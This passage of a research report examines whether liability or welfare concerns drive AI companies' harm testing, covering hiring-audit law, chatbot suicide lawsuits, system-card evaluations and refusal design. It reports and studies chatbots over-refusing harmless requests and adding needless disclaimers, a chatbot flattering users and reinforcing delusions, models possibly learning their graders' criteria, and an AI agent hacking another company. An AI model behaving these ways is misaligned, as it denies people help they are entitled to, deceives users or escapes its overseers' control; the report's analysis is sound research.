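Companies in all these fields risk discrimination lawsuits, so that risk alone can't explain why only some of them test. Companies probably test when specific rules make testing a way to reduce legal risk, and avoid it when the rules are vague and testing seems to create evidence against them. But specific rules aren't always enough. One participant said regulators don't enforce the ban on sexual orientation discrimination in financial services because they know the data is hard to get.

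The interviews also revealed reasons unrelated to discrimination law. EU privacy law gives extra protection to data on race, and many companies preferred not to risk collecting it. Others worried about bad publicity, cost or unreliable answers. But participants also described companies that started limited data collection after public complaints about biased services. A company that doesn't ask for its users' race may also be respecting their wishes, since many people distrust such questions. Interviews can't show how often each reason is decisive, and Andrus and colleagues found some participants through their own professional networks.

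Fear of creating evidence might also help explain why IBM's evaluation software doesn't test for copyright infringement. A publisher suing one of IBM's customers could use a score for copied passages as evidence. But IBM may simply lack the copyrighted books needed for such a test.

### Audits under legal privilege

A company that fears its test results will be used in court can try to keep them confidential. Attorney-client privilege generally lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. If the lawyers commission a bias audit to advise the company, the company can argue that the report is privileged. This protection is uncertain because in the US privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts.

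In the $10 million example, suppose privilege keeps the test result out of court, so that victims still recover only 5% after the company has found the flaw. Finding the flaw then costs the company $0.2 million instead of $2.7 million, so a company that has some other use for the result is more likely to run the test. But it no longer has a financial reason to fix the flaw, since fixing it costs $3 million and victims would recover only $0.5 million.

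Whether users benefit depends on who asked for the audit and why. A safety team with the money and authority to fix problems could use legal privilege to look for them more freely. A company that only wants to estimate its legal costs could read the report and fix nothing.

Legal privilege also makes it harder to tell which harms go unmeasured. Outsiders can't see confidential audits, so a company's lawyers may know a great deal about a harm even if the company has published no test for it.

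### New York City's hiring audits

A government can also order companies to test. New York City did this with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that the tool is in use.

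The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For example, if a tool recommends 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70, which would fail the 80% rule. A legal duty has thus produced a metric about what happens to applicants, but the metric doesn't show whether the tool rejected people who could have done the job. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

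Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count, in which only 19 published audits were linked to the law in its first six months.

These numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, or might be ignoring the law. We also can't tell from these numbers how many of the 18 employers would have commissioned an audit without the law.

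This discretion lets employers avoid publishing bad results. A rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.70 to support a discrimination claim, so an employer that expects such a ratio has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered. If many employers do this, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. An employer might also stop using the tool, which could be good for applicants.

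Fines could outweigh these incentives if the city caught enough violations. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) puts the penalties at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year would cost at least $182,500. In December 2025, however, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

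*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one. If all 17 were real, the city caught about 6% of them. In the $10 million example, a similarly low recovery rate of 5% left the company with no financial reason to test. According to a notice from the Comptroller, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Employers that ignored the law completely were therefore among the hardest to catch. The city has promised improvements.

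Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it could have side effects. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that firms required to disclose one aspect of quality may neglect others. An employer with a small testing budget might spend it all on sex, race and ethnicity and never check how its tool treats older or disabled applicants. Dranove and Jin also discuss bond issuers, which choose and pay the agencies that rate them. This gives the agencies a reason to be generous. Employers in New York similarly hire their own auditors, though the law requires the auditors to be independent.

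### What insurance changes

Liability has less effect on a company if an insurer pays the claims. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can make a company prefer not to know about a risk, even when finding out is free.

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing an accident, and the damage is equally likely to be $2 million or $18 million. A company that doesn't know which amount applies pays a premium of $1 million, 10% of the average damage. If it finds out, its premium becomes either $0.2 million or $1.8 million. The average is still $1 million, but finding out is a gamble, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle call classification risk. Knowing the danger helps the company choose the right precautions, but if that benefit is small, a cautious company may prefer the certain premium. This can happen under both strict liability and negligence. Without insurance, liability gives cautious companies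 a reason to learn about the risk.

The result depends on insurers knowing whether a company has tested. In earlier work, the same two economists found that if insurers can't tell, information is always valuable to the company. Insurers also commonly renew policies every year and may raise the premium after bad losses, which restores some of the incentive to prevent accidents. A large company whose shareholders hold many other investments may also not mind the gamble much.

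If an insurer excludes AI losses from a policy, the company has to pay the claims itself. Insurance then no longer affects the decision to test, but the company in the $10 million example would still save money by not testing. If victims recover only 5% of their losses, claims come to $0.5 million, far less than the cost of testing and fixing the flaw.

An insurer could instead require certain tests before covering a company. This could work even if the company would rather not know the results, as long as it needs the insurance. But the insurer would have most reason to require tests for harms that lead to claims. It might ask a hospital to test its chatbot for wrong doses, because injured patients can sue over them. It would have much less reason to ask for tests of false reassurance, which is hard to prove in court.

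## What changed in testing when chatbot harms reached the courts?

Suicide, delusion and emotional dependence among chatbot users offer a rough before-and-after test of whether legal exposure makes companies measure a harm. At the start of 2024, nobody had brought a wrongful death case against a chatbot company. By the end of October 2026, at least nine US states were suing OpenAI. Some tests appeared soon after lawsuits, as would be expected if lawsuits were the main reason for testing, but OpenAI was measuring replies about suicide and studying emotional use of ChatGPT before any bereaved family sued it.

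### The first two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, his mother, Megan Garcia, learned only afterwards that he had a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to role-playing characters. She sued in October 2024. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, lawyers on her side call the case the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

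Garcia sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google, alleging strict product liability and negligence. She also claimed that Character.AI knew its design was dangerous, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. In May 2025, the court refused the defendants' request to dismiss the case.

Developers could have learned of the danger before this case. IBM's white paper, published in the month Setzer died, already cited the Belgian man's suicide.

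In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI (*Raine v. OpenAI*). The table lists the main lawsuits alongside the main changes in testing.

| Date | In court | In testing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | – |
| March 2025 | – | OpenAI and MIT publish a study of emotional use of ChatGPT |
| Spring 2025 | Court refuses to dismiss Garcia's case | OpenAI withdraws a flattering update and adds tests for flattery |
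| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | – |
| October 2025 | – | OpenAI publishes figures on users in distress and adds two subjects to its baseline tests |
| December 2025 | – | Anthropic publishes results on suicide, self-harm and delusion |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | – |
| September 2026 | – | OpenAI reports under-18 tests for GPT-6 Astra and releases a mental health benchmark |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | – |

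### What OpenAI measured before Raine

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's baseline metrics for suicide and self-harm as "longstanding" and notes that its work on emotional reliance builds on earlier research. OpenAI's study with MIT appeared five months before the Raine suit.

OpenAI had discussed users' emotional reliance on GPT-4o even earlier, in the model's August 2024 system card (a developer's report on a model's risks and test results). ConductAtlas, a compliance service, has since framed the same passage in terms of liability. Its *OpenAI · GPT-4o System Card (PDF)* (2026) lists the US and EU authorities that might take action, and its analysis of "enforcement risk" is available only to paying subscribers.

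Fourteen months passed between the GPT-4o card and OpenAI's promise to make emotional reliance a standard test.

Testing for flattery changed faster. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after users complained that it flattered them and agreed too readily. Such behavior is irritating and can be dangerous, because a chatbot that agrees with everything may confirm a delusion. OpenAI added tests for flattery in response to public criticism, without a court order.

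GPT-5 came out in early August 2025, shortly before the Raine suit. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o and was better at avoiding flattery and unhealthy emotional reliance. Much of the work behind those improvements must have predated the suit.

Legal worries may still have contributed. Garcia's case was ten months old by then, and OpenAI's lawyers could see that their company might be sued next.

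### The October 2025 figures

Two months after the Raine suit, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis, along with scores for its models' replies. It also said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety tests for new models.

The method OpenAI describes follows the path from a listed risk to a safeguard unusually closely. Staff define the possible harms, start measuring them and check the definitions with outside experts. They then change the model or the product and measure again. OpenAI writes the definitions into detailed guides, which it also calls taxonomies, and uses the guides to train and score the model. The guide on emotional reliance covers signs that a user is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

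This is welfare framing, and it directly informs a test. OpenAI published it while grieving parents were suing the company, so a company under legal pressure can still publish a taxonomy that never mentions lawsuits. Classifying the framing by its wording alone would miss any influence the case had.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
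| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Acceptable replies, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable replies, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in unacceptable replies, automated test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall in unacceptable replies, real conversations | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

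The falls for the automated test follow from the two rows above them. The other figures are OpenAI's own.

The percentages of users are small, but OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. If 0.15% of a billion people showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be 1.5 million people every week.

OpenAI warns that such estimates are fragile because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are at risk. A detector that finds 90% of them, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. If the false alarm rate doubles, the total flagged rises from about 2,350 to about 3,350, even though the number of users at risk is the same.

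The scores for replies have a different weakness. The automated test showed an 89% fall in unacceptable replies about psychosis and similar problems between August and October. Clinicians found a fall of only 39%, even though they compared the October version with GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI considered worse than the August one. The gap is similar for emotional reliance. The automated and clinical figures are fairly close for suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had tested for much longer.

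The clinicians may simply have judged harder conversations or applied stricter standards. They also agreed with one another just 71% to 77% of the time. But OpenAI trained the model on the same definitions it used for scoring, so the model may partly have learned the scorer's criteria. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that another language model grades the replies, mainly by checking that they contain nothing the company's policies forbid.

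OpenAI kept its promise at the next opportunity. LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025) reports that the GPT-5.1 card, published in November, covered both mental health and emotional reliance. In its October announcement, OpenAI committed to running these tests but set no pass mark, so they can't be called release requirements, and outsiders can't tell how bad a score would have to be to delay a model.

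### Why the timing doesn't settle the cause

The order of events makes it plausible that the Raine suit hastened the new tests, but it can't show much more than that. OpenAI might have responded to the legal risk, the news coverage, or details about the harm that its staff may not have had before the suit.

OpenAI said it began with psychosis and mania for medical reasons. They are relatively common emergencies with severe symptoms, and its existing work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. Clinicians agreed with this choice. A company being sued would be unlikely to disclose a legal motive, but the medical explanation makes sense without one.

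The case counts against the idea that legal exposure always makes companies avoid measurement. OpenAI published its figures even though there were many plaintiffs who could quote them. One reason may be that a company gains little from not knowing about a harm once a family has described it in a public complaint.

### Nine states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The state wants civil penalties and changes that include limits on collecting data from children under 13. Florida also alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

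On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. A newsletter has since reported that Texas sued too (Newsroom America, *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation*, 2026). The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent.

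A claim of deception depends partly on the difference between what a company told the public and what it knew. The states accuse OpenAI of releasing models without enough safety tests, so a developer can't protect itself just by not testing. But they also use OpenAI's own admissions against it, about an AI agent that hacked into another company, Hugging Face. A cautious lawyer could read these complaints and advise a developer to test more and publish less.

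OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also offered to work with states on policies for the whole industry, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). An Associated Press story in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), reports that all the incidents in the suits may predate ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. The states doubt that this version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of its protections didn't work as intended.

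OpenAI has reason to take the suits seriously. Fortune reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures after nearly every state took similar action.

The eight October suits can't have prompted the tests that OpenAI published in September, and they haven't visibly changed the tests since. The headings on mental health and users under 18 in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, match those in its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from 7 October. But twelve days is hardly enough time to design a new test.

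### Laws on companion chatbots

Some states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which offer friendship or emotional support. *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app maker's website, refers to two state laws that require a protocol for users in crisis. Companies can meet this kind of requirement with a written document. Anthropic, for example, has published a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

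A regulator can easily check whether a protocol exists, but that wouldn't show whether it helps anyone. A law can also require a measurement, as New York City's does for hiring tools, but legislators would first have to choose one. It would be fairly easy to count the share of suicidal users who see a helpline number, but much harder to count the share who call it and feel better afterwards.

### What the 2026 system cards measure

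System cards now contain several tests of how models treat vulnerable users. The table covers OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), its two October cards, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

| Test | Where it appears | How the developer scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts from real use | GPT-6 Astra | Share of replies and actions that OpenAI's policies allow |
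| Hidden signs of self-harm or violence | GPT-6 Astra | Whether the model notices signs spread across a conversation and responds safely |
| Users under 18 | GPT-6 Astra | How well replies follow stricter rules for teenagers, in six categories |
| MentalHealthBench | October cards | How well replies meet weighted criteria |
| Simulated users | October cards | How the model responds to an artificial user who makes the conversation difficult |
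| User wellbeing | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | How the model responds to single messages and in longer conversations |

The test for hidden signs could catch a conversation like the Belgian man's, which became dangerous gradually. OpenAI also runs this test with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The company began that work with self-harm and harm to others, which are at the centre of the lawsuits. They are also among the worst things that can happen to a user, so a safety team with no legal worries might have started there too.

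Because most earlier tests had concentrated on crises, OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to develop MentalHealthBench, which also covers conversations about everyday stress or a difficult relationship. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria, or about four per conversation. The weights let a serious mistake count for more than a clumsy phrase, which the simple pass rates in most safety benchmarks don't allow.

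All six tests score what the model does, without tracking what happens to users afterwards. In one of OpenAI's sample replies, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers AI to people that it is there to add to human company, not replace it. This is probably a good answer, but it would get the same score whether the user then called a friend or kept chatting until morning.

Measuring outcomes would be difficult. No ethical researcher would randomly assign suicidal people to a worse chatbot, and a company that tracked users' mental health over months would raise privacy concerns. Emotional reliance would be easier to measure, because researchers could ask volunteers how much time they spend with other people and ask again later.

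OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 come closer to measuring outcomes than any of the scores do, because they concern signs of distress in users themselves. If the company published them every year, readers could see whether the share of users with a strong attachment to ChatGPT was falling. But OpenAI cautions that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable. Even comparable annual figures couldn't show whether ChatGPT had caused the attachment or attracted people who were already lonely.

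System cards also describe models more than finished products. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without the extra safeguards that ChatGPT users get, because those safeguards could hide a weakness in the model. This makes sense for engineers, but a parent who wants to know how the app treats a teenager needs a test of the app.

### A developer outside these lawsuits

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, is not a defendant in Garcia's case, the Raine case or the nine state suits. That makes it a useful but imperfect comparison, because a developer can learn from other companies' lawsuits.

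In December 2025, two months after OpenAI's figures came out, Anthropic published *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users*. It reported tests on longer conversations and on single messages about suicide and self-harm, including ambiguous ones where the user might be writing fiction or doing research. Anthropic also audited its models for flattery and for encouraging delusions. OpenAI had chosen much the same subjects, so a developer evidently doesn't have to be in court itself to test for them.

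Anthropic's later cards also show that publishing a test may commit a company to very little. In its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that replies about suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. It largely dealt with this by changing the instructions that Claude receives on Anthropic's own website, and released the models. The test did lead to a remedy, unlike many entries in a risk taxonomy, but a company that builds its own app on the same model wouldn't automatically get those instructions.

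Outside testing suggests that the improvement isn't limited to any one defendant. Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems, dating from May 2024 to July 2026, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes still struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. Fear of lawsuits across the industry could explain this pattern, but so could public concern or general improvements in the models.

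### Students who skip the learning

By comparison, there has been little litigation over students using AI to avoid learning, a harm on IBM's 2024 list. A student who sued would have to prove what they would otherwise have learned, and probably chose to use AI this way.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI introduces its tests for users under 18 by noting that AI can help teenagers learn. It then tests six categories: self-harm, emotional reliance, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The card has no score for whether AI helps teenagers learn, though OpenAI may study this elsewhere.

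Academics have built tests of how models treat learners, so difficulty isn't a complete excuse. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and used a language model to judge the replies. Learning and skill development had the worst results of any area. Models showed the desired behaviour in 45.9% of those tests, compared with 68.7% overall, and avoided undesirable behaviour in 16.3%, compared with 53.1% overall. Emotional support, by contrast, was a common strength.

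One would expect this pattern if lawsuits directed developers' attention, but the severity of the harms explains it equally well. A company that can fix only one problem should address harms related to suicide before those related to homework. Also, ImpactBench scores models' replies to simulated students, so it can't measure how much real students fail to learn.

The October suits may eventually provide a better test of whether lawsuits or the severity of a harm explain what companies measure, because Bernard and Hendrix list harm to critical thinking among the states' allegations. Skipping schoolwork has not become more dangerous, and academics have already shown that they can score a model's part in it. If system cards start to include scores for learning over the next year or two, the lawsuits would explain the change much better than severity would.

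## How does the framing affect refusals, warnings and other safeguards?

Developers often train models to score better on the tests they use, so a test's scoring rule can determine what kind of safeguard users get. A rule meant to protect people can reward a model for refusing to help them.

### How a scoring rule becomes a refusal

Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot that a friend took a high dose of sleeping pills and has been asleep for a long time. The teenager asks which pills could do this, and at what dose. A strict scoring rule might count any engagement with the topic as a failure. Under that rule, telling the teenager to call an ambulance would fail, just as listing dangerous doses would. The easiest way to pass is a flat refusal, because the same sentence works for every risky question and requires no medical knowledge.

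OpenAI used to train its models to comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method that replaced this in GPT-5. Each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for following the safety policy and another for helpfulness, and the model's reward is their product. A reply can count as helpful without giving users what they asked for, if it offers safe alternatives or explains a refusal well. The table applies both rules to three possible replies, using invented scores.

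| Reply | Strict rule | Safety | Helpfulness | OpenAI's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Pass | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Urges the teenager to call an ambulance, names no doses | Fail | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lists pills and dangerous doses | Fail | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

OpenAI tested the new reward by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of replies safe for the version trained with the new reward, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, an automated grader found that the new version gave unsafe replies slightly more often to openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think these failures were probably less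 severe.

This is good evidence that a scoring rule changes how a model behaves, but weaker evidence about users' welfare, because the reviewers judged text and nobody tracked what happened to the users.

Developers can have reasons other than fear of lawsuits for training a model to refuse. Yuan and colleagues describe refusals as an appropriate policy for early models, which were worse at making fine distinctions. But refusals would also appeal to a team worried about liability, since they leave no dangerous instructions for a plaintiff to quote.

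A strict rule can help find problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a test in which the model declined to name a drug dose for injection, then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic counted many such replies as failures because they gave procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. The company grades this strictly on purpose, to see more of the ways a model might fail. But a team that trained a model to raise the score could teach it to withhold safety advice from people who will inject anyway.

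### Counting needless refusals

Over-refusal is when a model declines a request it could have answered safely and usefully. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question that contains alarming words. Benchmarks typically measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many it declines. One such benchmark, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts.

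A benchmark that contains only harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a better design used in the benchmark FORTRESS, which pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart and scores the model on both.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in its test when it ran without special instructions. With the safety instructions used on claude.ai, it refused 0.34% of them, and the share of harmful requests it handled safely rose from 94.67% to 99.53%. But Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards in the released product. It acknowledges that its cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some harmless work, so users may have harmless requests refused more than 0.34% of the time.

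Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design in *RefusalBench* and found refusal rates between 0.1% and 94.6%. Each set of three prompts described the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The Anthropic models tested, all older than Fable 5.1, refused much more often than other companies' models.

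Some of those refusals may have been justified, so Weidener and colleagues also calculated Youden's J, which is roughly the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses 95% of both gets a J of zero, as does one that never refuses. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model can distinguish risky prompts from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

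Researchers disagree about whether safer models have to refuse more harmless requests. OR-Bench found a strong correlation between safety and over-refusal across 32 models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant correlation across 72 models, which refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. Within some model families, however, the more cautious versions refused more harmless instructions. Making an existing model more cautious will therefore probably lead to some over-refusal, even if the developer's competitors have found ways to avoid it.

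Counting refusals also misses models that answer but can't express partial doubt. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests models that check treatment recommendations for cancer patients. It counts failing to use the label "partially supported" as clinical over-refusal, because those cases need a specialist's review. The term fits poorly when a model wrongly approves a treatment outright, since that model is being too lenient.

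### What child safety practitioners thought of refusals

For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 19 US practitioners who work with young people, including five social workers and five educators. The others were psychologists, therapists, researchers and advocates. The research team, mostly from Microsoft, drew on documented cases of harm to prepare 12 messages from imaginary children in difficulty, including the question about sleeping pills. Each practitioner saw two or three messages, with two real chatbot replies to each, and said whether the child would end up better off, worse off or about the same.

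Practitioners objected that refusals left a child with nowhere to go next. One said that if a child who has always felt alone finally asks for support and doesn't get it, the child may conclude that "you can never reach out for any type of support".

They also objected to some replies that did engage. In one scenario, a child who has just had a bad grade asks which bridges in New York are more than 25 metres high, and some replies listed bridges. In another, a 14-year-old wants a present for a boyfriend who is turning 33, and some replies suggested gifts. A filter for forbidden content could pass these replies, although the first child might be suicidal and the second might be a victim of abuse.

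The replies the practitioners liked asked questions, pointed out the risk and directed the child to a trusted adult or a helpline. But accurate information could backfire. One practitioner thought that telling children that school staff must report abuse would scare many of them out of seeking help. The practitioner also doubted that the 14-year-old would call a sexual assault hotline, because a child who doesn't see the relationship as violent wouldn't think the number was for them. A company could cite both the warning about reporting and the hotline number in court as evidence that it had acted responsibly, even if they made the child less likely to talk to anyone.

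Cha and colleagues recommend scoring replies by whether they leave a child better or worse off. This would be harder than checking for refusals, because experts disagree about which replies help. When a chatbot told a child to talk to their mother, one practitioner endorsed the advice and another thought it could be very dangerous.

The study can't show how often refusals hurt children. It doesn't report how many practitioners objected to refusals, and its pairs of replies were deliberately chosen to differ. The interviews also took place in mid-2025, so newer models may reply differently.

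### Can an abrupt refusal cause harm?

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that a chatbot's refusal can itself harm the user. They describe a user who confides in a chatbot over a long conversation and comes to trust it. When the user mentions self-harm, a safety rule ends the conversation with a standard message. The user feels rejected while in distress and may be less willing to ask anyone for help afterwards. Ni and Yang call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm", by analogy with medical treatments that injure patients.

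This argument is conceptual. It relies on attachment theory and the ethics of therapy, where suddenly dropping a patient counts as abandonment, and illustrates the problem with one anonymous social media post. Ni and Yang say they aren't presenting accumulated evidence and acknowledge that a chatbot doesn't have a therapist's relationship with its users.

They propose that chatbots explain their limits early, acknowledge the user's feelings, say which rule applies and offer a choice of next steps. That seems kinder than a standard message, but their sample script ends by inviting the user to come back and continue, which could deepen the emotional reliance that OpenAI now tests for.

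*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian et al., 2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Both groups rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07. With so few people and such varied answers, the difference could easily be due to chance. The examples came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, which probably lowered both averages.

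Interviews with 16 of the participants showed why an average may not mean much. One man, who lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had done the right thing. A disabled woman avoided crisis lines because she feared a visit from the police.

She also preferred blunt refusals to gentle ones, because she could at least tell when a safety rule had taken over. Her preference suggests that softer refusals aren't always better. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives, but some users may be more confused if the refusal is hard to find among friendly paragraphs.

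### Medical and legal advice

When a user asks for professional advice, the safest reply for the company may not be the safest for the user. If a chatbot refuses to discuss doses, it can't give the woman with failing kidneys a wrong one. But she may guess, and take too much. She would probably be safer if the chatbot asked about her kidneys, explained why the usual dose could be too high and told her to talk to a pharmacist before taking anything.

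One man interviewed by Tang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. When he mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He hadn't asked for medical advice, and he found the suggestion infantilising.

Companies' rules for customers also cover professional advice. An October 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* still prohibited tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional. Many users wrongly took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, explains that the tools would keep working as before and that the new wording was essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's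 *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* similarly describes such terms as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users.

In this case, liability framing changed the contract but not the chatbot's answers, so the woman's risk of an overdose would stay the same.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* focuses more on welfare, with a set of requirements for uses that "pose an elevated risk of harm to individuals". But these requirements, too, govern how people use the product, so readers can infer little from them about how the model answers.

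### Why did medical disclaimers disappear?

Sharma and colleagues found that medical disclaimers fell gradually, from about a quarter of answers in 2022 to 12.4% with the 2023 models, 7.5% with the 2024 models and about 1% in 2025. This decline counts against the view that fear of liability dominates the design of chatbots.

The disclaimers were also oddly placed for a legal safeguard. The 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included them in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake could poison an identifiable person. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added them to 68.8% of its chest X-ray interpretations and 2.1% of its answers to written questions. Google could be sued over either kind of answer, so legal exposure alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

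Part of the overall decline could reflect the choice of models, since only one dated from 2022. But the rate also fell within a single product line. GPT-4o's disclaimer rate for mammograms dropped from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November.

Disclaimers may have become less common because developers trusted their models more. Across the medical images, more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models tended to be both more accurate and less cautious, so the correlation can't show that one caused the other. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that developers may have prioritized fluent, engaging conversation. Competition may have contributed too, because developers now advertise lower rates of needless refusal, and a team trying to make a model less cautious could easily remove disclaimers in the process.

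Companies may still have worried about liability but moved their legal protection from the chatbot's answers to terms of use and standing notices. The decline is therefore good evidence against the view that fear of liability dominates what chatbots say, but much weaker evidence about how companies make decisions in general. The cause of the decline is unknown because developers don't publish the changes that led to it.

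Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. A disclaimer that never changes is easy to ignore. A professional in the study by Tang and colleagues suggested a warning more like a medicine label, listing signs that the chatbot was no longer helping and might be doing harm. This would give users something to act on, whereas "AI can make mistakes" mostly serves as a record that the company warned them.

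### Where both framings lead to the same safeguard

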